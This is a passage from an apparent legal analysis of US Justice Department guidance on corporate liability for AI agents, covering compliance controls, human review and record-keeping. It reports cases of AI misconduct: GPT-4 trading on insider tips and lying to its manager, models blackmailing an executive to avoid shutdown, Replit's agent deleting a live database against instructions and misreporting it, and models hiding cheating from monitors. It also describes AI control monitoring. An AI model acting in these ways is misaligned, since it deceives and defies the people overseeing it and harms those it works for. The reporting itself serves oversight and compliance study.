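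Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which says its current senior leaders knew nothing about the scheme and that it is cooperating with investigators. Liaw was a senior executive, though. Jay Clayton, then the US attorney in Manhattan and now a head of the White House's Super Intelligence Force, said the defendants acted "to drive sales and generate revenues". Such sales benefit the employer, so if the allegations are true, prosecutors could argue that the company is liable too. But they also describe its compliance team as a target of the deception.

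The company may still face some legal risk. According to Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, Liaw's lawyer disclosed that the company had received a grand jury subpoena, and the judge moved Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027. A subpoena is a demand for evidence, and companies that are only witnesses also receive them.

Other chip cases are similar. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people with trying to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California hardware company and ship them to China through Thailand (MCAC's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, 2026). In the fall, federal authorities arrested the owner of a California technology company, whom they accused of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China (Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*).

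These prosecutions protect a national advantage in AI, but companies can learn little from them about running an AI system safely. The same shipments would have been illegal even if the buyers had wanted the servers for weather forecasting.

### Using AI to commit fraud

AI has made an old method easier in some fraud cases. In June 2025 the department announced charges against five people, including two owners of marketing companies in Pakistan, in connection with $703 million in allegedly false claims to Medicare and to private insurers that run Medicare plans. The defendants allegedly obtained patients' personal details through theft and deceptive marketing, then sold them to laboratories and medical equipment suppliers.

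They also allegedly used AI to make fake recordings of patients agreeing to receive products. A supplier could play such a recording to an auditor who asked whether the patient had wanted a knee brace. Medicare and the insurers paid out about $418 million. The law against health care fraud covers the scheme whether the recordings are made with actors or AI.

In August 2025 Troy Health, a North Carolina insurer, also admitted using its own AI and automation software to enroll people in its Medicare plans without their consent. It signed a non-prosecution agreement and agreed to pay a penalty of about $1.4 million. The enrollments were a deliberate business practice, so prosecutors did not need to determine the software's goal.

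In November 2026 a federal judge sent a Florida man to prison for using AI voice and video cloning software to impersonate a popular online streamer in a private deal. He tricked the creators of a memecoin, a cryptocurrency based on a joke or a celebrity, into paying about $260,000 for a fake endorsement, according to *Florida man who used AI to impersonate popular online streamer* (Phillips, 2026).

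The sentence came about three weeks after the department launched its Super Intelligence Task Force. Federal cases normally take months to go from charge to sentence, so prosecutors almost certainly started this one before the task force existed.

### Setting rents with software

The department's antitrust case against RealPage deals more directly with how an AI system works. RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords, including a product called AI Revenue Management. In August 2024 the department and eight states sued the company under the Sherman Act, the 1890 law against monopolization and agreements that restrain trade.

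The lawsuit alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage private information, such as their tenants' rents and lease end dates. The software used this information to recommend rents to all of them. Lisa Monaco, then the deputy attorney general, said that "training a machine to break the law is still breaking the law".

If two landlords on the same street have empty apartments, each would normally worry that the other might cut rents first, and one of them probably would before long. But if both follow software with access to the leases in both buildings, it can advise them both to hold out for higher rents. Their tenants could then pay as much as if the landlords had agreed on rents, even if the two never speak to each other.

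The department added six large landlords to the case in January 2025. One of them, Greystar, agreed to settle that August, and RealPage followed in November. Under its proposed settlement, RealPage would pay the federal government nothing and admit no wrongdoing. It would have to stop using competitors' private data when it recommends a rent, and any private data it used to train its models would have to be at least 12 months old. It would also have to redesign features that discouraged landlords from lowering rents, and accept a monitor. A federal judge has to find the settlement in the public interest before it becomes final.

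Tenants had also sued privately, and in 2025 Greystar and other landlords agreed to pay more than $141 million to settle those claims.

The government's case against RealPage was civil, so it did not have to prove intent. The Supreme Court held in 1978 that criminal antitrust charges require intent, but that an agreement's effect on competition can be enough in a civil case. The case is therefore a more useful example than the fraud prosecutions for companies whose software causes harm that nobody clearly intended. RealPage said in December 2024 that the department had closed a criminal investigation into rental pricing.

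The settlement is also unusually technical, with rules on the age of the company's training data. The department says it is not a general regulator, but it could negotiate these rules because it had first alleged that the company had broken an existing law, and because the rules would bind only that company.

### The request for an antitrust exemption

The Sherman Act also limits what AI developers can agree among themselves about safety. In 2026, AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so they could coordinate a slowdown in AI development, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The Trump administration dismissed the request in October as "moat-digging", business slang for protecting a company from competitors.

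A laboratory that delays a powerful model for six months of extra testing may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't. Each laboratory might accept a delay if the others did too, but a promise among competitors to hold back their products is the kind of agreement the Sherman Act was meant to stop. A company convicted under the Act can be fined $100 million or more, and an individual can go to prison for up to ten years. Customers who win a civil case receive three times their losses.

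Good intentions would be a weak defense in an antitrust case. In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court ruled against the society in 1978, holding that courts applying the Sherman Act should ask how an agreement affects competition, and that anyone who thinks competition itself is unsafe must take the argument to Congress.

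The department has also challenged an agreed slowdown before. In 1969 it sued the major American carmakers for allegedly delaying pollution controls by agreeing not to compete in developing them. The companies settled that year. Unlike delaying equipment the public wanted, pausing AI development might protect the public, but the legal objection to an agreement among competitors is similar.

The request had some support in Congress, where senators tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to the annual defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). In September, Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety rules while seeking permission to agree on limits (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

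That month, a private lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of having already coordinated a slowdown, possibly harming paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The lawsuit shows why informal assurances from the administration would not have been enough, because customers and state attorneys general could still sue even if the department promised not to. Only Congress could protect the companies from all such lawsuits.

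Some critics of the industry agree with the administration. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse, though they also propose a way to structure safety talks. Their suspicion is reasonable, since companies that agree to slow down can keep selling their current models while spending less on the next ones. But the "moat" explanation is incomplete, because a pause that bound only today's leaders would give challengers time to catch up. It would protect the leaders only if it also held back the challengers.

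Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues that existing law lets companies do more joint safety work without an antitrust exemption than the debate suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) invited contributors to debate a similar view, that courts can already recognize genuine and narrowly designed cooperation.

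Companies can request a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge a plan they have described. In July 2020 the department used such a letter to let six drug companies share information about manufacturing capacity for Covid-19 antibody treatments, on the understanding that they would not discuss prices. AI companies could reasonably seek a similar letter before sharing methods for testing whether a model helps people build weapons.

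An agreement on release dates is much harder to defend, because it directly restricts what customers can buy. The Defense Production Act lets the president approve some voluntary agreements among companies and gives participants a defense against antitrust claims. But that would need the support of an administration that has already called the idea moat-digging. For now, each laboratory can legally slow down by itself, but agreeing to do so together is risky under existing law, even if a joint pause would be safer.

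### What the cases have in common

In each of these cases, government lawyers could point to something that people had decided to do.

| Case | Part played by AI | Main law | Human decision at issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nate | Subject of a lie | Securities and wire fraud | Allegedly misleading investors about automation |
| Super Micro servers | Product | Export Control Reform Act | Allegedly hiding the servers' real destination |
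| Medicare recordings | Tool | Health care fraud | Allegedly faking patients' consent |
| Troy Health | Tool | Health care fraud | Enrolling people without their consent |
| RealPage | Tool | Sherman Act | Allegedly pooling competitors' private data |

The criminal cases are also mainly against individuals. Troy Health accepted a penalty without being prosecuted, and the department's suit against RealPage was civil. Neither case began with an AI system doing something its owner did not want. So these cases offer little guidance on AI agents that cause harm while everyone at the company means well, which is the subject of much of Blanche's memorandum.

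An older case comes closer. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car struck her and stopped. It then started to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, which nobody at Cruise had intended.

In November 2024, federal prosecutors charged Cruise with providing a false report to influence an investigation. The company's report to the federal road safety agency did not mention that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian. Cruise admitted the charge, paid a $500,000 fine and entered a three-year deferred prosecution agreement.

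People at Cruise knew about the dragging when the company filed the report, so prosecutors did not have to attribute knowledge to the car's software. A company whose AI agent causes an accident may likewise face more criminal risk from what its staff say afterward than from the accident itself.

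## How prosecutors judge a company's controls over AI

When prosecutors suspect a crime involving an AI system, they have to judge the company's controls as well as its employees' intentions. Weak controls are seldom a crime in themselves, but they can lead prosecutors to deny the company a declination (a decision not to prosecute) or to require it to pay for a compliance monitor.

Under Blanche's third principle, prosecutors begin with the Justice Manual's usual questions about whether a company's compliance program is well designed, has enough resources and authority, and works in practice.

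Suppose an importer of building supplies uses an AI agent to find plywood suppliers, negotiate by email and place orders. The agent starts buying from a mill on the Treasury Department's sanctions list. A purchasing manager recognizes the mill's name and knows the orders are illegal, but lets them continue because the price is good. The manager has committed a crime on the importer's behalf, so prosecutors must decide whether to charge the importer too. They will want to know what the importer had done to prevent the crime.

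### The three standing questions

A well-designed program starts with a risk assessment of which laws the company is most likely to break and how. The importer can't do that until it knows where it uses AI. Its buying agent deserves most of the attention because it can sign up a foreign supplier overnight and do much more damage than the tool that writes product descriptions. A sensible program would check every new supplier against the sanctions list before the first order, and recheck existing suppliers whenever the government adds names.

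The importer needs these checks even if it bought the agent from a software vendor. The Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs has long included questions on how a company manages its suppliers and contractors, and an AI vendor is a supplier. The vendor may also update the agent's underlying model without the importer noticing, so tests from January may not reflect how the agent behaves in June.

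Prosecutors judge a company's compliance resources partly by comparing them with what it puts into its business. In September 2024 Nicole Argentieri, then head of the Criminal Division, said prosecutors would consider whether companies put "the same resources and technology" into using data for compliance as they do in their business, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. Daniel Kahn, a partner at the law firm Davis Polk, took this to mean that if a company uses AI, prosecutors would want to understand any gap between its business and compliance resources. For example, an importer that spent $2 million on its AI buying agent but left one employee to check suppliers' names with a spreadsheet would struggle to explain the difference.

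Prosecutors said that before TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024, it had kept its budget from growing under what it called a "flat cost paradigm", although its profits and risks were rising.

Compliance staff need authority as well as money. A compliance officer at the importer who spots the mill's name should be able to stop the agent without first persuading the sales director.

The day after the guidance came out, Andrew Weissmann, a former head of the department's Fraud Section, accused the department of ignoring its own standard. He wrote that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had never had a chief compliance officer and was only now looking for one. Blanche had nevertheless said he had no reason to think Nvidia was anything but a "good corporate citizen", which Weissmann attributed to friendship with the president.

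Prosecutors apply the guidance to companies they are investigating, and Weissmann knew of no open investigation into Nvidia. So the complaint is about whom the department chooses to investigate, and the guidance does little to constrain that choice.

Even a well-funded, well-designed program can fail in practice. The importer's software might check each supplier against the sanctions list but match only exact spellings. If the mill spells its name in English with one extra letter, the order goes through. The importer could find this fault by running a few misspelled names through the check. Weiss's advice to welcome independent testing makes sense, because engineers who build a check tend to test it for the errors they already thought of.

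### The 2024 questions on AI

The Justice Manual's questions are very general, and the Evaluation has supplied the detail since 2017. In March 2024 Lisa Monaco, then deputy attorney general, told the Criminal Division to add the risks of AI to the Evaluation. The division released the fifth version that September (Jestin, Bitkower and colleagues, 2024, *Key Insights from DOJ’s September 2024 Update*).

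Argentieri said prosecutors would look at how companies manage the risks of AI "both in their business and in their compliance programs", according to Law360's *DOJ Adds AI Risk To Corporate Compliance Program*. At a bank, that would include the risks of its lending software and of the software it uses to catch money launderers.

In simplified form, the Evaluation's main questions about AI are these:

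- How does the company assess AI's effect on its ability to comply with criminal law?
- Has it made the risks of AI part of its wider risk management?
- How does it govern the use of AI in its business and its compliance program?
- How does it limit unintended harm from the technology?
- How does it guard against deliberate or reckless misuse, including by insiders?
- What controls does it have to make sure that AI is reliable and that people use it lawfully?
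- Do its controls keep AI to the intended purposes?
- What baseline of human decision-making does it use to assess AI?
- How does it hold people accountable for their use of AI?
- How does it train employees to use AI?
- Does it monitor and test whether AI is working as intended?
- How quickly can it detect and correct AI decisions that conflict with its values?

Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Gives Prosecutors AI Risk Assessment Rules for Company Talks* (2024) highlighted the extent of human involvement as a subject prosecutors would raise in settlement negotiations. The question about a human baseline is the hardest to interpret. It may mean that a company should compare AI's decisions with those its employees used to make. If clerks wrongly approved 2% of invoices and the software wrongly approves 1%, the software has a lower error rate than the baseline. But if the clerks handled 10,000 invoices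 a year and the software handles 500,000, wrong approvals have risen from 200 a year to 5,000. A prosecutor investigating false billing might care more about the total than the error rate.

Lawyers were still preparing clients for these questions in 2026. In March, *AI and Corporate Compliance* (Blikshteyn, Newman and Issar, 2026) advised companies to address AI risks proactively because the department clearly saw them as a new kind of compliance problem.

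Most of the 2024 questions suit a tool that employees use, or a system that makes one narrow kind of decision. The Evaluation defined AI to include fully autonomous systems, but none of its questions directly addressed what a company had authorized a system to do by itself. This was understandable, since few companies in 2024 let software negotiate contracts or pay bills alone. Blanche's guidance mainly adds a principle on delegation.

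### Delegating work to an agent

Under this fourth principle, prosecutors examine what the company permitted an AI system to do, who was responsible for overseeing it, and whether the controls were reasonable given the risks of the work. Companies should also be ready to explain the tools they use to track and reduce those risks, according to Smalley.

An agent's permissions determine which accounts it can open, how much it can spend and whom it can contact. Companies often grant too many, because an agent that keeps stopping to ask for access is less useful. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with Replit's AI agent. He had repeatedly told the agent not to change anything without permission, but it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. Replit's chief executive apologized and said the company would automatically separate development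 databases from live ones. That separation should prevent an agent that ignores an instruction while building an app from reaching the live data.

When several departments share responsibility for an AI agent, all of them may fail to oversee it. At the importer, the technology department installed the agent, the purchasing department uses it, and the compliance department wrote the policy on it, so each can reasonably assume that another is monitoring it. The importer could avoid this by making one manager responsible for the agent, but that manager also needs the time and knowledge to do the job. Someone who supervises forty agents alongside other work may be formally responsible for them without being able to oversee them properly.

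The importer doesn't need the same controls for everything the agent does. It could let the agent reorder on its own from approved suppliers, because someone can usually cancel a mistaken order. But a person should approve each new foreign supplier, because a single payment to a sanctioned company can break the law and the importer may be unable to get the money back.

### Why an instruction to "follow the law" is not enough

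Blanche warned that "technical permissions and instructions to 'follow the law' do not by themselves establish effectiveness", as Smalley quotes the memorandum.

Permissions limit what an agent can reach, but the same permission usually covers both lawful and unlawful acts. For example, the importer may have capped each order at $20,000 and given the agent access to only one bank account. A $15,000 order from the sanctioned mill would still be within both limits.

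An instruction to follow the law covers every unlawful act, but an agent can't recognize one without the relevant facts. US sanctions generally extend to any company at least half owned by sanctioned people, so whether an order is legal can depend on who owns the mill. An agent that reads only the mill's website may never find out. The importer needs to enforce the instruction with a check, such as a search of ownership records that runs before each payment and blocks the order if it finds a problem.

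AI models also sometimes disobey instructions when they have all the information they need. In *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure*, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-4 act as a stock trader for a simulated firm. The firm was doing badly, and its management had made clear that it did not approve of insider trading. A colleague then passed on a tip about an unannounced merger. GPT-4 traded on the tip about three-quarters of the time and usually gave its manager a different reason for the trade. Instructions that strongly discouraged illegal acts made such trades much less frequent but did not eliminate them.

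Anthropic found something similar in 2025, when it tested models from several developers in a simulated company where they could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an executive. Explicit instructions against blackmail reduced it but did not end it.

Both experiments put models under artificial pressure, and the models are now old. Current models may well follow such instructions more often. But a company whose agent makes thousands of purchases a week needs the agent to follow them almost every time, and the company can't tell from the instructions alone whether it does.

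### Whether human review helps

Many companies respond to these risks by requiring a person to approve an agent's actions. This can work when requests are rare, but people who see too many stop reading them carefully. Hospitals have had this problem with software that warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Overriding them was often right because many were trivial, but doctors used to dismissing trivial alerts can miss a serious one.

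If the importer's agent sent a manager 400 approval requests a day, spending one minute on each would take nearly seven hours, and few managers would keep that up for long.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect. Green also argued that the policies create a false sense of security and let agencies shift blame to the person reviewing the algorithm.

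Prosecutors have good reason to ask more than who was in charge. They could ask how long the reviewer had for each request and how often the reviewer rejected one, since a manager who approved 100,000 requests in a row probably wasn't an effective safeguard.

A company can get more out of its reviewers by choosing carefully what they check. Suppose the importer's agent places 10,000 orders a year, 10 of them with sanctioned suppliers. A reviewer who checks 200 orders at random has only about an 18% chance of seeing even one of the 10. Checking the first order placed with each new supplier instead, perhaps 300 orders a year, would take 50% more work but would catch every sanctioned supplier the agent adds.

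Software can also help choose which AI outputs people review. In *AI Control*, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write programs and try to hide flaws in them. They used a weaker but more trusted model to score how suspicious each program was, and reserved limited human review for the most suspicious ones. This and related methods did considerably better than simpler safeguards. The researchers assumed that human reviewers would recognize any flaw they saw, but reviewers in a busy purchasing department would probably miss some.

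### What managers need to know

Smalley reports that prosecutors will also consider how well a company's leaders understand the risks of AI and whether they have introduced suitable controls. To meet this standard, directors need to know which decisions the company has handed to AI and what could go wrong with them, but they don't need to know how a neural network works.

Companies should also be able to explain how managers learn of incidents and respond to them. Knight Capital, then one of the largest stock traders in the United States, failed badly at this in 2012. A technician installing new trading software missed one of eight servers, and when the market opened on August 1, old code on that server began sending orders by mistake. In 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades and lost over $460 million.

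The Securities and Exchange Commission found that Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not set them up as alerts and staff did not usually read them. The firm paid $12 million to settle the commission's case.

Knight's software was much simpler than an AI agent, but a company using agents can make the same mistake. It could have a serious warning pause the agent as well as notify a named person, so that the agent does no further damage if that person is unavailable.

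A company also has to make sure that its board hears about serious problems. In 2015, listeria in ice cream from Blue Bell, a Texas company, killed three people. A shareholder sued, alleging that managers had received repeated reports of contamination while the board had no regular process for discussing food safety. The Delaware Supreme Court let the lawsuit go ahead in 2019, holding that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a reporting system for the company's central risks. Shareholders of a company that earns most of its money from AI agents could use the same argument against its directors.

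Employees may notice trouble before any monitoring system does. A clerk might wonder, for example, why plywood from a new mill is so cheap. If managers treat such questions as a nuisance, other employees are unlikely to ask them. The 2024 Evaluation therefore also covers whether companies discourage whistleblowers, as Law360 reported.

### Credit for finding and repairing the damage

Blanche's promise that prosecutors may credit a good program even after it fails has a precedent. In 2012 Garth Peterson, a managing director in Morgan Stanley's real estate business in China, pleaded guilty to conspiring to evade the bank's internal controls. He had secretly arranged for himself and a Chinese official to profit from a property deal. Prosecutors declined to charge Morgan Stanley, which had reported the matter and cooperated. They noted that the bank had trained Peterson on the law against foreign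 bribery seven times and reminded him to comply with it at least 35 times.

A company could not defend its control of an AI agent in quite the same way. The training and reminders helped show that Peterson had gone against the bank's wishes, but telling an agent 35 times to obey the law would still be the kind of instruction that Blanche considers insufficient. The company would have to point to checks that could have stopped the agent, or at least caught the problem soon afterward.

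Early detection matters most when the company acts on it. If the importer finds the sanctioned mill after three weeks, it should stop the orders and work out why its check missed the name. It should then look for other suppliers the check missed for the same reason, and deal with the manager who kept quiet. Replacing the agent with a newer model would not fix the problem if the fault was in the sanctions check.

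The importer must also decide quickly whether to report itself. Under the federal Sentencing Guidelines, a company gets the largest reduction for reporting an offense only if it reports promptly and before an imminent threat of disclosure or a government investigation. The importer's bank and shipping company have their own records of the purchases, and either might notice the mill's name first.

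A company that monitors more closely will find more violations and have to decide whether to report each one. Some managers may conclude that they are safer not looking. Credit for detection is meant to counter that incentive. But Blanche wrote only that prosecutors "may" give credit and that early detection "can" support a finding that the program worked, so a company has to report before it knows how much the report will help.

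### What counts as reasonable

The obvious objection to the delegation principle is that companies can't know in advance which controls a prosecutor will consider reasonable, because Blanche requires no particular test or technology. The speed at which AI changes makes this harder. A control that seemed reasonable when a company installed an agent may look careless a year later, when the same product can do far more and other companies' accidents are widely known.

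Courts have long applied similar standards to new technology. In March 1928 two tugboats lost the coal barges they were towing in a storm off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radios, so their captains missed the weather reports that had sent other tugs into harbor. Few tug companies supplied radios, but in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) a federal appeals court still held the tugs' owner liable. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

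That was a civil negligence case, so it doesn't bind prosecutors judging a compliance program, but it suggests that a company shouldn't rely too heavily on having done what its competitors did.

OpenAI's July 2026 incident may already have raised the standard. Law360's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents A 'Warning Shot' For Cos. Everywhere* predicts that as cyber incidents caused by agents come to be seen as foreseeable, more people will expect companies using advanced agents to have reasonable protections. A company that gave an agent broad internet access in June 2026 could plausibly say it had not imagined the agent breaking into another company's systems, but by the fall that claim would have been much harder to believe.

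Prosecutors also judge controls after they have failed, which makes it harder to be fair. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked people to judge whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Of those who judged the decision in advance, 24% thought the city should take the precaution. Of those who learned that a flood had happened, 57% thought the city had been negligent not to take it. Asking them to guard against hindsight made little difference. The Justice Manual has prosecutors assess a program as it stood at the time of the offense, but hindsight may make this difficult.

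The department holds that a risk-based standard can adapt. Prosecutors can expect more of an AI laboratory than of a plywood importer, and more of both as AI agents become more capable. Robinson notes that the task force can also revise the guidance.

The 2024 Evaluation supports this view. When Blanche issued his memorandum only two years later, the Evaluation already lacked direct questions about what companies let AI agents do. A detailed list of required controls would probably have become outdated even faster, and companies might have kept following it after it stopped being useful.

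Companies need examples to learn what a flexible standard requires. The department already publishes some of its declinations. When it declines to charge a company over an AI agent's conduct, it could describe the controls that persuaded it, so that other companies can compare their own with them.

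## What records of AI activity prosecutors will look for

A company that wants credit for its controls must show prosecutors what those controls did. Under Blanche's fifth principle, prosecutors test whether the company's records "permit a reliable account" (the memorandum, as quoted by Robinson) of what its AI systems did. They apply the same test to what people did, including the instructions and warnings they gave and the decisions they made.

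Investigators can't usefully interview an AI agent about a suspicious contract the way they could interview an employee who signed one. If nobody kept the agent's instructions, investigators may never learn why it acted.

### A contract changed overnight

Robinson gives the example of an AI agent that changes the price in a supplier contract, emails the supplier and books the order overnight without any employee taking part. Suppose a furniture maker uses such an agent and supplies an army base under a contract that reimburses its costs. At 1 a.m. the agent offers a wood supplier 10% more for the army's wood in return for a discount on wood for the company's other customers. The supplier accepts, and the agent books the army's wood for $220,000 instead of $200,000. The company bills the army for the full amount, and an auditor notices five months later.

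The legal result depends on who thought of the deal, although the army has overpaid by $20,000 in every case. If a purchasing manager told the agent to shift costs onto the army, the manager has probably committed fraud and the company is liable too. If the manager only asked for cheaper wood for retail customers and the agent came up with the deal, there may be no crime. If the supplier's salesperson proposed the deal by email, investigators will want to talk to the salesperson.

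Investigators would need several records to tell these possibilities apart:

| Record | What investigators could learn from it | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Whether a manager asked for the price shift | The company, and perhaps briefly the AI provider |
| Permissions | Whether the agent had authority to change prices alone | The company or the agent's vendor |
| Model version | Which AI model the agent was using that night | The AI provider, and the company if it noted the version |
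| Tool calls | What the agent did in other software, and in what order | The company, the vendor and any outside services |
| Messages | Who first proposed the deal | The company's email host and the supplier |
| Approvals | Whether a person agreed to the new price | The company's purchasing system |
| Alerts | Whether anyone received a warning | Monitoring software and staff inboxes |

A tool call is a request from the model to other software, such as a command to look up a price or send an email. A log of these calls, with their times and results, is the closest thing to a chronological account of what the agent did overnight.

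The company can't fill a gap in the log by running the agent again, because AI models often answer the same prompt differently. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to a model 1,000 times with its deliberate randomness switched off and got 80 different answers. The provider may also have replaced the model before the audit.

Records are most likely to be incomplete where work passes from one company to another. The furniture maker's agent might run on a software vendor's platform, use a model from OpenAI and get timber prices from a third firm. Each company keeps logs for its own purposes. The vendor might record the agent's request for a price but not the reply, and the model provider might delete the prompt after 30 days, four months before the auditor's call. Unless the logs share a reference number for the task, investigators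 have to match them by time, which is difficult if the agent handled fifty contracts that night.

One of the memorandum's sample questions is whether independent personnel can reconstruct an agent's actions across systems and third parties. An engineer who built the agent may be able to explain a confusing log from memory, but may have left the company or have reasons to defend the agent.

The company's own records can also fail to show that the agent acted. If the agent works through the purchasing manager's email account, the email system will record that the manager sent the 1 a.m. offer. Giving the agent its own account avoids this.

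The company will probably have to collect most of these records itself. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Tells Prosecutors to Gather Information from Subject Companies* describes older guidance in which the department told prosecutors to seek data from a company before approaching its cloud provider.

### Asking the model why it acted

An investigator could ask the agent why it raised the army's price, but its answer might be wrong. After Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database in 2025, it told him that the data could not be restored. He tried anyway and got the data back. A model asked later to explain an action usually has only the saved records to work from, so it may write a plausible explanation to fit them.

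Many models also write out their reasoning before they act. This reasoning is better evidence because it dates from the time of the decision, but it can leave out what influenced the model. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that an expert favored one answer. When the hint changed the answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39%.

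A model can also settle on an answer well before its written reasoning shows it. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), Boppana and colleagues predicted models' answers from their internal activity. They could cut off up to 80% of the reasoning text on easier questions with little loss of accuracy, but only about 30% on harder ones. This suggests the models used more of the written reasoning to reach an answer on harder questions.

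Written reasoning is still worth keeping. OpenAI researchers tested whether a second model could catch a model cheating on programming tasks (Baker and colleagues, 2025, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*). The second model caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the first model's reasoning, compared with 60% when it saw only the actions. But when the researchers penalized the first model for writing about cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it.

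These experiments used old models or tasks unlike purchasing, so the percentages may not apply to the furniture maker's agent. The results still suggest that investigators have a strong lead if the agent wrote that the army "won't notice" a higher price. If it wrote only about market conditions, a manager may still have told it to overcharge the army, so investigators should check the prompts and tool calls.

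### Zero data retention

The memorandum gives zero data retention as an example of a choice prosecutors should examine. Under this arrangement, an AI provider does not store a customer's prompts or the model's answers after processing them. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of business customers' use for up to 30 days to look for abuse, and sometimes keeps them longer. With zero data retention, it leaves the customer's content out of those logs.

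The arrangement limits only the provider's copy. The customer's own software still sends each prompt and receives each answer, so the customer can save both.

The exceptions are extensive. The table compares OpenAI's current terms for business customers with those in Anthropic's *API and data retention*.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the arrangement | OpenAI must approve the customer | The customer must ask Anthropic to enable it |
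| Most capable models | OpenAI can exclude a model for particular customers after written notice | Fable and Mythos models from version 5 on require 30-day retention unless Anthropic agrees otherwise |
| Agents hosted by the provider | Not eligible; OpenAI keeps their data until the customer deletes it | Not eligible; Anthropic keeps transcripts until the customer deletes them |
| Suspected misuse | OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material | Anthropic may keep flagged prompts and answers for up to two years |
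| Outside tools | Their own policies apply | Their own policies apply |

Anthropic also keeps the results of its automated safety checks for customers with zero data retention. If a company uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's agent platform, the cloud provider holds any data kept under the 30-day rule, so the company has to look for it there.

Anthropic does not block customers with zero data retention from using features the arrangement doesn't cover, such as running code on Anthropic's servers, so a company can use one without realizing it isn't covered. An engineer at the furniture maker could switch on such a feature, and a lawyer there might then wrongly tell investigators that the provider had kept nothing.

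Companies choose zero data retention mainly to protect sensitive information. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives customers' financial records, health data, business plans and research as examples. Information that a provider never stores can't leak from its archive or be subpoenaed from it. In May 2025 a judge hearing the New York Times's copyright lawsuit ordered OpenAI to preserve output data it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had erased. The order, which stayed in force until September, didn't affect business customers with zero data retention.

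Providers have their own reasons to keep data. In June 2026, Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention rule for its most capable models, even for customers who had zero data retention. Businesses objected, and by September Anthropic was backing away from the rule, according to *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026). It planned a new safety system that would eventually give customers the same privacy as zero data retention, but its current terms still include the rule.

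OpenAI took a different approach in August, announcing automated checks that look for misuse across a customer's related requests without showing the content to OpenAI's staff. To use these checks with zero data retention, a company must store the content on infrastructure it controls, so it has a copy it can give to prosecutors.

According to Robinson, prosecutors should ask whether the choice of zero data retention was reasonable given the risks of the use, and whether the company kept other evidence. A hospital that uses AI to summarize patients' notes can answer both questions well, because the notes are highly sensitive, a doctor checks each summary, and the hospital keeps the medical record. The furniture maker would have more trouble answering them if it had kept no logs of its own, because its agent can commit $220,000 overnight and timber prices are much less sensitive than medical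 notes.

Prosecutors will probably also consider when a company adopted zero data retention. A company that adopted it on its privacy officer's advice two years before any trouble will be easier to believe than one that adopted it the week after an employee complained about the agent.

### What a company could keep instead

The furniture maker could route its agent's traffic through its own server and save a copy of every prompt, answer and tool call. Some providers make this easier. Anthropic is testing a feature that exports a log of AI activity to a service the customer chooses. The feature works with zero data retention, and the customer decides how long to keep the log and who may read it.

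Ordinary business records can fill many of the gaps. The 1 a.m. email, the supplier's reply and the order would all exist even if the company had never logged a prompt. A dated history of the agent's standing instructions and permissions would also help, since these can change weekly and the current version may differ from the one in force that night.

These records are of little use if someone can edit them undetected, so the company should store the logs where neither the purchasing manager nor the agent can change them. It could also have an internal auditor pick one order each quarter and try to reconstruct it from the records alone. The company would then have an answer ready if a prosecutor asked the memorandum's question about independent personnel.

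A company doesn't have to keep every record for the same length of time. Under the National Archives and Records Administration's *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, a government agency doesn't create a federal record just by using an AI platform. Whether it must keep a prompt or answer depends partly on whether officials relied on it in a decision or circulated it. The guidance doesn't apply to companies, but the furniture maker could sensibly take a similar approach. It might keep the complete record of each price negotiation for five years, the usual time limit for bringing federal charges, and delete drafts of product descriptions after a month.

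### Reasons to keep less

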